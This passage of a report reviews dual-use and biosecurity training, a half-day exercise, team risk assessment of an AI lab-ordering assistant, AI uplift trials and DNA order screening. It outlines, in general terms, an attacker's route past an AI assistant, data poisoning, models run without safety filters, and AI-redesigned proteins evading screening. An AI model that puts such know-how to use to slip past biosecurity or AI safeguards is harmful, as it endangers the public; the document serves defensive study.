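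Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, compared scientists with the standards they set for their own field. In early 2022 they wrote to 347 people at a prestigious American university who alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They received 183 replies and kept 127, dropping those from people who had rushed or failed an attention check. They asked most respondents about one kind of risk, assigned at random. Respondents said how often a typical scientist in their field should consider that risk, and how often they considered it in their own laboratory. In the table, respondents meet their own standard if they considered the risk at least as often as they said a typical scientist should.

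| Kind of risk | Had formal training on it | Students, postdocs and staff who met their own standard | Faculty who met their own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 70% | 4 of 19 | 3 of 6 |
| Deliberate misuse of materials | 13% | 1 of 24 | 1 of 7 |
| Release of information that others misuse | 7% | 4 of 22 | 4 of 6 |

Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because most respondents had been trained on accidents, yet 15 of the 19 non-faculty researchers still thought about accidents less often than they believed a typical scientist should. Respondents weren't indifferent to the risks either, since 82% of those who answered about deliberate misuse agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it, and the figure for the release of information was 93%. But only seven people thought career pressures encouraged scientists to spend time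 on any of these risks.

The groups are very small and come from a single university, and the answers are self-reported. Nearly all the respondents worked with fairly low-risk organisms, so some may have had good reason to think about misuse only rarely. Even so, most fell short of a standard they had chosen themselves.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025. Nearly all were students, and most were studying computer science or data science at one private American university. Respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5, then rated how risky they found ten AI products whose dangers the questionnaire did not name. The named risks averaged 3.70 and the products 2.98 (the paper also gives 3.10 for the products, but the individual scores average 2.98). Privacy, for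 instance, scored 3.98 as a named risk and 3.14 when respondents considered a home assistant that learns its owner's habits.

Yu and colleagues conclude that students who can name a risk may still fail to recognise it in a realistic setting. They may well be right, but the questions about named risks and those about specific products measure slightly different things. A student can worry a great deal about privacy in general and still reasonably judge one home assistant fairly safe. Technical students were more concerned about the named risks than students from other subjects, but they did not rate the products as significantly riskier and were more willing to use them. Their technical knowledge may have made them more confident as well as more aware of the risks.

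The survey's respondents were students and none of the risks it named was specifically biological, so it can't show whether working AI researchers would recognise a biological danger. None of these surveys observed what anyone did; the closest measure was people's own reports of how often they think about a risk. Greene and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published in 2020, of ethics discussions in working laboratories. A similar trial of dual-use training would have to measure whether people later changed an experiment, asked for advice or held back a result.

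### Whether everyone needs the training

In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2022), Sam Weiss Evans, who writes on the governance of biotechnology, used the drug-discovery case to argue that all research is dual-use. He thinks a university that responded to the surveys by training only the people who work with dangerous pathogens would miss the next unexpected risk.

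Evans argues that American oversight relies on lists of known pathogens and known suspects, so most of the money and attention goes to work that officials already consider risky. New dangers are therefore most likely to appear where nobody is looking. The drug company was such a place, because its staff meant well and did most of their work on computers, which lists of pathogens do not cover. Since nobody can predict which harmless-looking project will turn out to pose a risk, Evans wants researchers to keep considering security from the first design to publication. He would teach them to do so from high school to postgraduate level.

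Evans does not think training alone would be enough. Scientists win jobs and grants for producing results, and few get credit for asking how their work might cause harm. He wants funders to pay for work on such questions and to put people from other disciplines on the panels that judge proposals. He also wants the US government to re-examine a 1985 directive that keeps fundamental research free of security controls unless it is classified. He insists this is an invitation to continuing discussion, not to more regulation and paperwork.

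If all research is dual-use, though, the label doesn't help anyone decide where to spend their time. There is also some reason to think dangerous projects are rare. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that the United States spent billions more on biodefence research after 2001, yet reviewers flagged very few studies, and people kept citing the same handful of experiments. Either there was little to find or the reviewers noticed only the kinds of danger they already knew. Evans's argument depends on the second explanation, but a count of flagged studies can't show which is correct.

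A workable compromise is to give every project a short checklist, as Greene and colleagues suggest, so that most pass quickly and experts can concentrate on the rest. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office offers a free one, which *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes as a web-based tool for life scientists. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written for people who take the organisation's biosecurity course or join its hackathons, treats dual-use as a spectrum in which some work should be done openly, some should be done only with experienced collaborators, and some needs serious security.

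In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (Issues in Science and Technology, winter 2026), a former FBI agent explains that under US criminal law, dual use depends on intent or the lack of a legitimate purpose, not on the organism or technique. That test helps prosecutors decide whom to charge, but it is much less useful in a classroom, where nearly all the students have good intentions and need to learn how someone else might misuse their work.

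### Ways of teaching

Courses reach the most people, but few students have to take one. Olsen and Lee, who wrote a set of lesson plans for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American organisation, knew of no compulsory biosecurity class for general life-science students (*Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, 2025). Righetti and Boulanin write in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that most technical universities don't teach dual-use risks, and that where there is an ethics class, students may see it as unrelated to engineering.

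Olsen and Lee designed their lessons to fit into an existing course, taught by its usual teacher. In a single class period, university students read a fictional case for ten minutes, discuss it for about half an hour, and finish by considering what researchers could do differently. In one case, a researcher has trained a model on influenza data to help choose the yearly vaccine and is afraid to publish it. Graduate students then examine their own research in the same way. A class like this can get someone to ask for the first time whether their work could be misused, which is what the drug company needed, but it won't teach them to judge a difficult project.

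Students learn more about a particular project in the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), where nearly 6,000 students a year work in teams to engineer biological systems. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* describes iGEM's safety and security programme as it stood around 2020. Each team assessed its own risks. Professional reviewers then checked every project twice, before the team started laboratory work and again before it shared its results. A separate company screened the genetic parts. Hard cases went to a volunteer committee of specialists and current or former regulators. A careless team could be disqualified and reported to its university, while good safety work counted towards medals.

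In 2018 a European student team wanted to order a gene from a disease-causing bacterium through a Canadian supplier. The team first named a strain on an export-control list, then gave a different, unlisted strain on its form. The committee was satisfied that the team could do the work safely. It was much harder to settle whether the order needed an export licence, because the same gene exists in both strains, and even the Canadian government's biosecurity specialists were unsure. The students eventually bought the part inside the European Union, where the question did not arise. They had learned that the rules can be unclear even to the people who apply them, which a lecture on export control would probably have left out. iGEM then took the problem to the international group that maintains the list.

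In 2017, another team, from the University of Lethbridge in Canada, found a gap in the screening of DNA orders and worked with the industry's consortium to strengthen the screening. Such stories suggest that the students act on what they learn, but the stories come from within iGEM, and nobody compared these teams with similar students outside the competition. The programme's main advantage over a course is that students have to answer the questions before they can continue work they care about.

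BlueDot's strongest recommendation is mentoring. An experienced person advises on one project before it starts, and can say which similar projects went wrong and which institutions could handle the work safely. Good mentors are scarce, and experience in the wrong field may not help. The drug company's scientists, for example, had decades of experience between them. A team that combines AI with biology should probably look for a mentor from the field its members know least.

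Joint exercises bring together people from different fields. In Olsen and Lee's workshop, small groups of people with varied backgrounds each discuss a different case with a facilitator for 40 to 50 minutes. They then form new groups, so that everyone has to explain a case to people who haven't read it. This takes more organising than a class. It is meant for learners, unlike expert workshops that try to estimate a real risk.

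Some journals and conferences ask authors for a statement on the wider effects of their work. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" recommends such statements in grant applications and submissions to review boards as well. Writing a statement doesn't directly teach researchers about the risks. They have to think of the risks themselves, and at a conference they do so after they have finished the work. Greene and colleagues' respondents expected dealing with information risks to be most burdensome at that stage. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the burden at 2.39 during project design and 3.29 during writing and publication. A statement in a grant application is more useful, because the applicant can still change the plan.

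People who change fields, or regularly meet with people from another field, teach their colleagues in the course of ordinary work. Ladish presented a chemical-weapons problem to hackers in terms they already used. Some institutions make such contact routine. Evans cites the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, which includes security, ethics and legal experts in its reviews of proposals, and advisory groups at DARPA that begin work while a research programme is still being designed. The knowledge can leave with the person, though, so an institution that relies on one employee with experience in several fields should have her train a successor.

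### What each specialist needs from the other two

A machine-learning engineer needs a biologist to explain which of a model's outputs could have consequences outside the computer, and how much laboratory work it takes to turn a prediction into a real substance or organism. Without that knowledge, she may dismiss a serious result as mere data or panic over a harmless one. She also needs a security engineer to teach her to ask who besides the intended users could access or copy the model, and whether anyone would notice. She needs only enough biology to recognise when she should consult a biologist about a project, not a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

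Security engineers have to learn that some of their usual reactions could do damage in a laboratory. Disconnecting an infected computer is sensible in an office, but a laboratory computer may control a freezer full of irreplaceable samples or the ventilation that keeps a room contained. Before an emergency happens, they should ask biologists which equipment has to keep running. Machine-learning engineers can teach them why testing a model differs from testing ordinary software. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a single refusal is weak evidence of how it will behave, and someone who tampers with its training data can change its behaviour without touching its code.

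The most useful lesson for biologists from machine learning may be that a dataset can reveal more than the paper it accompanies, and that other people can train a model on it for purposes the biologists never considered. Biologists should also know that a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence about organisms unlike those in its training data. Security engineers can teach them that an attacker may get in through an ordinary email or the connection a manufacturer uses to service an instrument. Biologists should report odd behaviour in their equipment early, even if the cause turns out to be a faulty cable.

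### A half-day exercise

Suppose an AI researcher, a cybersecurity researcher and a biosecurity researcher spend a morning reviewing an invented proposal called Rise. A university wants to lend 200 households a small heated box for their sourdough starter, the mixture of flour, water, yeast and bacteria that makes bread rise. Sensors in each box will record the temperature and every feeding. A model trained on these records will predict when a starter needs feeding and adjust the heat over the internet. At the end, the university will publish the model and all the data, including each household's postcode.

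The timetable is based partly on Olsen and Lee's lesson plans and the risk-management steps that Righetti and Boulanin set out for roboticists.

| Time | What the three do |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Say what each means by "safe" and "biosecurity", and agree that anyone may stop a discussion that is becoming too specific |
| 9:15 | Read the proposal alone and write down the worst realistic outcome, without talking |
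| 9:35 | Explain in turn the part of the project that belongs to their own field, while a colleague from another field repeats it back |
| 10:20 | List what could go wrong, and score each item from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 1 to 3 for harm |
| 11:00 | Break |
| 11:15 | Decide for each item whether to accept the risk, avoid it, reduce it or pass it to someone better placed, and name a person to do the work |
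| 12:00 | Deal with a surprise: a manufacturer offers to sell the boxes next month if the university skips the remaining checks |
| 12:20 | Apply the same questions to one real project each, in general terms |
| 12:45 | Finish |

The biologist finds little wrong with the proposal, though the others will probably expect her to find the problem because it involves live microbes. Bakers have kept such cultures for centuries, and she asks only that households throw away a mouldy starter instead of posting it to the laboratory. The security engineer notices that all the boxes share one password, so a stranger could turn up every heater at once. The machine-learning engineer sees from the feeding records that a household which suddenly stops feeding its starter has probably gone on holiday. With the postcodes attached, the published data could help a burglar decide which street to target.

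They then rate the burglary as fairly likely and moderately harmful (2 × 2 = 4), and a house fire as unlikely but very harmful (1 × 3 = 3). Multiplying the scores ranks the fire below the burglary, which the security engineer finds absurd. The biologist points out that they needn't agree on the order, because both remedies are cheap. The university can fit a switch that cuts the power above a fixed temperature, and give every box its own password. It can also remove the postcodes and publish the feeding records only as weekly averages across all the households.

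The manufacturer's offer tests whether the group will keep to its decision under pressure. The machine-learning engineer may want to accept, because 10,000 boxes would improve her model. Somebody has to ask who is entitled to refuse, and the group may discover that none of them is. If there is time, they can also run the project through Dual-Use Quickscan, a checklist for life scientists. It would presumably clear the yeast but not cover the risk from a burglar, so a mixed group is still useful after everyone has filled in the form.

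A harmless project such as sourdough suits the exercise better than a frightening one, because all three participants can speak freely, take their notes home, and join in without knowing anything about pathogens. They may find sourdough too trivial to take seriously, so the last half-hour, spent on their own projects, is important.

### How the teaching fails

A teacher who tries to make the danger vivid by listing the worst things students could do with their skills creates another information hazard. BlueDot warns that detailed attack scenarios could serve as instructions if they leak from a controlled setting, and that tests of whether AI models help with dangerous biology could show a malicious user which model to choose. A teacher can avoid most of this by using invented cases, as Olsen and Lee do, and by teaching questions instead of answers. The drug-discovery case works well without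 describing the method, because its lesson is that experienced people had never considered the problem.

Training also fails when it becomes a formality. American laboratories always require biosafety training, and Olsen and Lee say that some trainees do only the minimum needed to comply. Trainees could easily treat a compulsory dual-use module the same way. Another contributor to the 2026 letters in Issues in Science and Technology, a former adviser to the US commission on emerging biotechnology, distinguishes "caring for" a concern from "taking care of" it by ticking a box. Asking people to apply the lesson to their own current project makes box-ticking harder, although they can still give a superficial answer.

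The former FBI agent gives a reason to keep trying. He says that in two decades of such work, the earliest warnings came from a graduate student who saw an unexpected pattern, or a facility manager who noticed that the work did not match its stated purpose, and never from lists or fixed rules. He hopes that education can turn scientists into a "neighborhood watch". This is one man's experience, and a neighborhood watch can also single out people who seem foreign or odd. Training should teach scientists to look at the work and its purpose, not at a colleague's background.

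Training fails most seriously when it teaches people to see a danger but leaves them no way to act on it. In Greene and colleagues' survey, faculty strongly agreed that considering risks was officially part of their job, while students, postdocs and staff were divided. A doctoral student who objects to an experiment may be objecting to the person who will write her references. Training can't remove that conflict, but it can teach her whom to call outside the laboratory, and the university can protect her when she does. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" suggested a hotline to the authorities for reporting anyone who appears to be making toxic molecules for no medical purpose.

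Authority is also weak when any member of a group can go ahead alone. BlueDot gives the example of 24 people who each decide that a project is too risky, and a twenty-fifth who does it anyway. All 25 may have taken the same course. iGEM could disqualify a team that ignored its reviewers, but a researcher working at home with a downloaded model has no reviewers. In an organisation, whoever runs the training should find out beforehand who can pause a project, how quickly, and who decides when it can resume, and give participants those names before they leave.

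## Assessing a risk together

When a university, company or ministry asks people from the three fields to assess a real risk, it usually has a decision to make, such as whether to release a model or connect a machine to the internet, so the assessment, unlike a training exercise, has to produce an answer. The group needs to agree on the order of its work, or its members will start arguing about safeguards before they have settled who the attacker is. The assessment has seven steps.

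| Step | AI researcher | Cybersecurity researcher | Biosecurity researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the question | Describes what the system can do now and what its next version may do | Shows which machines, accounts and data it touches | Says which outcomes could harm people outside the laboratory |
| 2. Choose the people | Suggests someone who has tested similar models | Suggests someone who runs the network every day | Suggests someone who has done the laboratory work recently |
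| 3. Agree on a threat model | Explains which models an attacker could get, and with which safeguards | Explains how intruders usually get in | Explains who has sought biological agents before, and what stopped them |
| 4. List the attacker's steps | Marks the steps where a model could help | Marks the steps that need access to a computer | Marks the steps that need materials or practised hands, and keeps the list general |
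| 5. Decide what to measure | Tests the model with its safeguards on and off | Attacks a copy of the system | Designs a harmless stand-in task |
| 6. Record disagreement | Says how soon a new model could change the answer | Says what the logs could miss | Says which biological assumptions nobody has tested |
| 7. Assign the follow-up | Repeats the tests on new models | Checks that repairs work | Takes urgent concerns to the laboratory or the authorities |

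Recent workshops have tried most of these steps, though rarely all at one workshop. An invented case shows how they fit together. A university owns a robotic laboratory that makes enzymes for outside customers. It wants customers to order through an AI assistant, which would turn plain-English requests into instructions for the robots.

### Choosing a question

The group can work out whether a customer could use the assistant to get something made that the staff would have refused, and the university can act on the answer. The broader question of whether AI is dangerous in biology would keep the group busy for years.

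A broader question can produce few new answers. In *Securing converged technologies*, a study for the British government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) interviewed 16 experts, mostly from cybersecurity, and held a three-hour workshop with four more. They asked which emerging technologies, and which combinations of them, would matter most for cybersecurity over the next 10 to 15 years. The experts hardly went beyond lists that NATO and the European Union had already published. They named nine pairs of technologies, including AI with biotechnology, but described no combination of three or more, and they were hesitant about dates.

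The experts advised concentrating on technologies that are close to use, because their effects on security often become clear only then. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, prefer a slightly earlier moment, when a technology is mature enough to discuss realistically but its designers can still change it. The university's assistant is at about that point, and it will be much harder to withdraw once customers depend on it.

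### Small groups with shared assumptions

The British experts may have given similar answers partly because they were similar people. Dwyer and Brough recruited all but one of them from their own professional network, and they warn that this narrowed the range of views. The experts specialised in cyber policy, computer science, cyber defence, international relations and the study of the future, and none came mainly from biology.

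Other recent meetings were small too. RAND, an American non-profit research institution, and Helena, which works on global problems, held a workshop in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) lists AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists among the 22 participants. Small teams looked for ways to reduce the risk at different points, from the abilities of AI models to weaknesses in supply chains. A second workshop on 7 May brought together 15 people, described by RAND as experts in biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy. Neither description mentions computer-security specialists, although the January teams discussed weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

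Keeping such meetings small helps people speak more freely and limits how many of them can leak something sensitive. But those who accept an invitation to a workshop on AI and biological weapons probably already think the danger is serious. The organiser should invite at least one well-informed sceptic and somebody who works with the system every day. In the university's case, that could be the technician who loads the robots, who may know that nobody reads the order log at weekends.

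Collecting opinions before the most confident person speaks also helps. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop that RAND Europe held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research received questionnaires beforehand, then discussed when a risk becomes unacceptable, what research they needed and how they could share resources.

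Batalis and colleagues divided their participants into groups of four or five and aimed to give each group someone who understood the practical problem, someone who knew the technology, someone who had run government programmes and someone who studied attackers. The discussion still wandered at times because members lacked basic knowledge of one another's subjects. The organisers suggest an introductory session or better background papers.

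### The attacker's plan

For the robotic laboratory, the threat model might describe a customer with some biology training, a few thousand dollars and a stolen account, who wants a forbidden product. He has to log in, word his order so that the assistant accepts it, rely on the laboratory having the right materials, collect the product and avoid being noticed by anyone who reads the logs. This list names no organism or method, but it shows the university five places where it could stop him. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends safeguards at similarly varied points, including filters on biological design tools, better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, and surveillance for outbreaks. If the list becomes too detailed, the biosecurity researcher should interrupt and record only the kind of obstacle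 the attacker faces.

Some groups go further and act out an attacker's choices. Violet teaming combines this red teaming with blue teaming, in which people work out defences, and also considers the people, laws and institutions around a technology. A violet team can discuss a system that nobody has built, whereas red teams in AI and cybersecurity usually attack a working one. Batalis and colleagues believe their pilot was the first attempt to use violet teaming, which other researchers proposed in 2023.

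Their workshop examined one imaginary technology in three sessions of about an hour each. It was AI for a surveillance system that would detect any disease-causing microbe in samples from people and the environment, including microbes that nobody was looking for. The participants first played advisers to the US Department of Defense and chose the most useful capabilities. They then played a well-funded group planning a biological attack, which had to decide whether the technology was worth acquiring. Finally, they played officials who had to introduce it and deal with the weaknesses they had just found.

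Much of the public debate at the time was about AI designing worse pathogens. The groups found that using this technology for that purpose would have been slower and more complicated than the alternatives. An attacker would do better to feed the system false data or break into it, causing a flood of false alarms that hid a real attack or destroyed confidence in the system. False alarms can undermine confidence even without an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) notes that naturally occurring microbes often triggered BioWatch, an American programme for detecting the release of biological agents in cities, and that these errors undermined trust in it.

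In the final session, one group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result. No cybersecurity measure could rule this out, so the group proposed that officials call the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts pointed out that the agency in the scenario had no legal authority to do what the others suggested, and the group changed the plan.

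The organisers announced at the start that a session on solutions would follow the attack, and they think this made people franker about the risks. That seems plausible, since an engineer who expects her colleagues to cancel her project has a reason to keep quiet about its flaws. But the organisers were judging their own workshop, had no comparison group and do not say how many people took part. They left some details of the attack scenario open, which slowed the groups down because they argued over what to concentrate on, but also led to the most original ideas.

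The university's staff could easily worry so much about weapons that they overlook the risk of a rival company using a stolen account to copy customers' designs or spoil their orders. The violet team avoided this mistake.

### Which biological capabilities to test first

A group assessing a biological AI model faces far more possible dangers than it can test. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose starting with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, either by making a pathogen spread more easily between people, cause worse disease or evade immunity, or by helping someone recreate or obtain a pathogen with pandemic potential. A 2024 US policy on laboratory research gave experiments of this kind the highest priority. The policy's other category covers nine broader kinds of result, such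 as more potent toxins and resistance to treatment. Pannu and colleagues think models should be tested for these too, but later.

Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, overwhelm hospitals and force governments to take containment measures that are themselves harmful. A toxin can injure many people, but it does not pass from them to others. Pannu and colleagues also want to leave most of biology alone, since governments have found it legally and practically difficult to restrict scientific information. If evaluators concentrate on the few capabilities that could cause the greatest harm, other researchers can work with little interference.

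Like Evans, they distrust lists of known pathogens and would test for capabilities instead. Biotechnologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, which a list of whole organisms does not capture. A list can also make people feel safer than they are. Lists still help a laboratory decide who may take a whole organism out of the freezer.

This order of priority departs from ordinary biosafety, which pays more attention to smaller and more common accidents. A group that follows it may know little about the problems its laboratory is most likely to have. The order also rests largely on predictions. Pannu and colleagues gave several AI capabilities as examples, but by the time of their paper researchers had fully achieved and validated only one, the design of virus variants that evade existing immunity. The order suits a model trained on biological data better than it suits the university's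 assistant, whose most serious weakness may be that someone could steal a password.

Each type of model needs its own tests. Evaluators can ask a chat model written questions, but many biological models accept only sequences or structures, so evaluators have to give them a computational task. Someone then has to make the design to find out whether it works, which could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same ability using something harmless.

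### Why expert opinion needs experiment

OpenAI's o3 model beat most experts on virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures knowledge and short tasks on a screen, although people often take such scores as a sign of what a beginner could do with the model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put beginners in a real laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked there for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They were taught safety and how to use chatbots, and nothing else.<br>

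About half the participants, chosen at random, had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

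| Share of beginners who complete the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how well both groups would do. In cell culture, 55.3% of the internet-only group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded. Experts had expected it to be hard for beginners, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

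Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to show that AI was useless. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have done anything from cutting beginners' success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, although it more likely helped than hindered them. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, though both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

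The trial used mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best, and there seems to be no newer randomised laboratory trial as of early November 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans have since re-examined the participants' chatbot conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right pieces of DNA but only 12 had gone on to assemble them correctly, so the obstacle appeared to be manual skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%. The chatbots had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overstate novices' skill at the bench, though, because people who chose the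 right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab.

Scientists still disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The cell culture result gives this argument some support, but the very low completion rate for the whole sequence does not. The argument is also expert opinion, and expert opinion did not predict this trial well.

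AI seems to help beginners much more when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than those with only the internet. Robots could turn this computer work into physical experiments. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. We may therefore learn little about the university's assistant from a trial of beginners doing lab work by hand, because the assistant doesn't need a person to do that work.

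Companies are trying other ways to close the gap between tests and laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may not show how confusing a failed experiment can be. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, in which beginners wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection compared its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gave beginners material uplift. The trial had so few participants, and one result so extreme, that it could hardly rule out that both models helped.

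The university can run a better experiment cheaply. For one week it treats a harmless yellow enzyme as forbidden, and colleagues try to order it 20 times through the assistant and 20 times through the old form. The group agrees beforehand that if the assistant lets even one order through, it will stay offline until someone has fixed the fault and repeated the test. Participants at the Paris workshop strongly supported "if-then" rules of this kind, which are hard to bend once everyone has seen the result. A clean result would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the assistant let through one forbidden order in seven, 20 attempts would miss the problem about 5% of the time, and a determined attacker might use cleverer methods than the testers.

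The Paris participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to measurable signs of risk, whereas the violet team found its best ideas in open discussion. A group can do both. It needs scenarios to discover dangers such as false alarms or stolen designs, and measurements to decide whether those dangers are large enough to act on.

### Recording disagreement

Suppose all three researchers write that misuse of the assistant is "unlikely". The AI researcher means a one in five chance over the next year, the cybersecurity researcher means one in 50, and the biosecurity researcher means one in 10,000 and is thinking only of an attack that kills someone. They appear to agree, but their probabilities differ widely and they aren't all estimating the same event.

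Each researcher should write down a probability, a time period and an exact description of the event before hearing the others' estimates. Some of the differences will disappear when they compare descriptions. The group should record the remaining differences, with each person's reasons and the evidence that would change their mind, rather than average them. The average of one in five and one in 10,000 would match neither person's view. A single number can also make a guess look more precise than it is, so a range is often better. Numerical estimates are still worth making because they can be checked against results. The forecasters in the novice trial gave figures, so anyone can see how far off they were. If they had said only that AI "could significantly help" beginners, almost any result would have fitted their forecast.

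Reports can be just as vague about how many people held a view. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a roundtable in Washington with over 50 experts on AI, biology and technology policy. The published account attributes its conclusions to "several" or "many" participants, so a reader can't tell whether a proposal had seven supporters or 40. It also lists five policy options, including a programme to measure AI uplift quickly and stronger DNA synthesis screening, but adds that no participant necessarily endorsed them. The organisers may have wanted to protect people who had spoken freely, but an anonymous vote would also have protected them while showing how many supported each proposal.

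The Federation of American Scientists described the experts' disagreements more precisely. Some participants worried mainly about beginners with chatbots, and others about skilled attackers with design tools. Someone worried about beginners will want chatbots to refuse more requests, while someone worried about skilled attackers will put more effort into controlling access to specialised tools. Background papers for the meeting described a further split over whether biological weapons are inevitable or still face major technical barriers.

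### Giving the next step an owner

Many assessments end with a list of recommendations. The Paris workshop produced eight, including stronger coordination among government agencies and more investment in measuring risk. These are sensible, but too general for an official to act on right away.

RAND and Helena tried to avoid this by holding two workshops. In January, teams proposed safeguards, sketched how to introduce them and said who should be responsible. In May, a second group worked out how to tell whether each safeguard had succeeded, what resources and cooperation it needed, and what might hinder it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that by August RAND had published a strategy with nine kinds of safeguard. This is a clear improvement on a list of recommendations, but a plan can name a government department that never agreed to do the work, and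 neither RAND nor Helena can give it orders. Participants at the Washington roundtable also complained that responsibility was scattered among agencies and companies, and that too few people championed the subject.

A smaller group can at least finish by naming someone to be responsible for each task. The head of the robotic laboratory might take charge of checking orders, and the university's security chief might make sure that someone reads the logs at weekends. The vice-president who will decide whether to switch on the assistant should attend the last hour. Each task also needs a deadline and a budget, and the person responsible must have agreed to do it.

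An assessment also goes out of date when the model changes. One participant at the Washington roundtable said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The university should therefore repeat its 20 orders whenever the supplier changes the model behind the assistant, even if the supplier calls the change minor.

A two-day workshop can't keep repeating tests for years. Dwyer and Brough's experts favoured lasting relationships between specialists, perhaps through a long-term task force. Britain has since announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could take on some of this work. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is supposed to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It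 can run follow-up tests credibly only if it is free to report bad results about companies that may provide two-thirds of its resources.

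## Finding and fixing a weakness in DNA order screening

Unlike the robotic laboratory, which was an invented case, the Paraphrase Project dealt with a real weakness, and its members repaired it as well as assessing the risk. In autumn 2023, researchers at Microsoft discovered a serious weakness in the software that DNA sellers use to catch dangerous orders. They told the people who could fix it, worked with them in confidence, and published the findings in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The project is probably the best-documented case of AI, computer-security and biosecurity specialists handling a problem together from discovery to repair.

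### How sellers check an order

Biologists can order genes from companies that manufacture DNA. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length ones in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Because these companies can refuse to make the DNA, they are well placed to stop someone who wants to build a toxin or a virus.

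Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that sellers compare both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because someone can change the DNA without changing the protein much. The seller also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

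Most flagged orders are probably innocent. In June 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ordered DNA for detecting mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The seller's check flagged the smallpox sequence, and NIST had to go through further customer screening before the order could proceed. NIST then sent the same order to other sellers and found that their procedures differed.

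The sellers largely built this system themselves. In 2009 they formed a group that became the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) a year later. It now has more than 40 members, many of them competitors, in 10 countries. Government lists of dangerous agents don't specify every sequence a seller should look for, so the consortium has also had to compile a shared database, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* points out. Screening catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one already in the database, so AI-redesigned proteins could escape it.

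### From a workshop question to a repair

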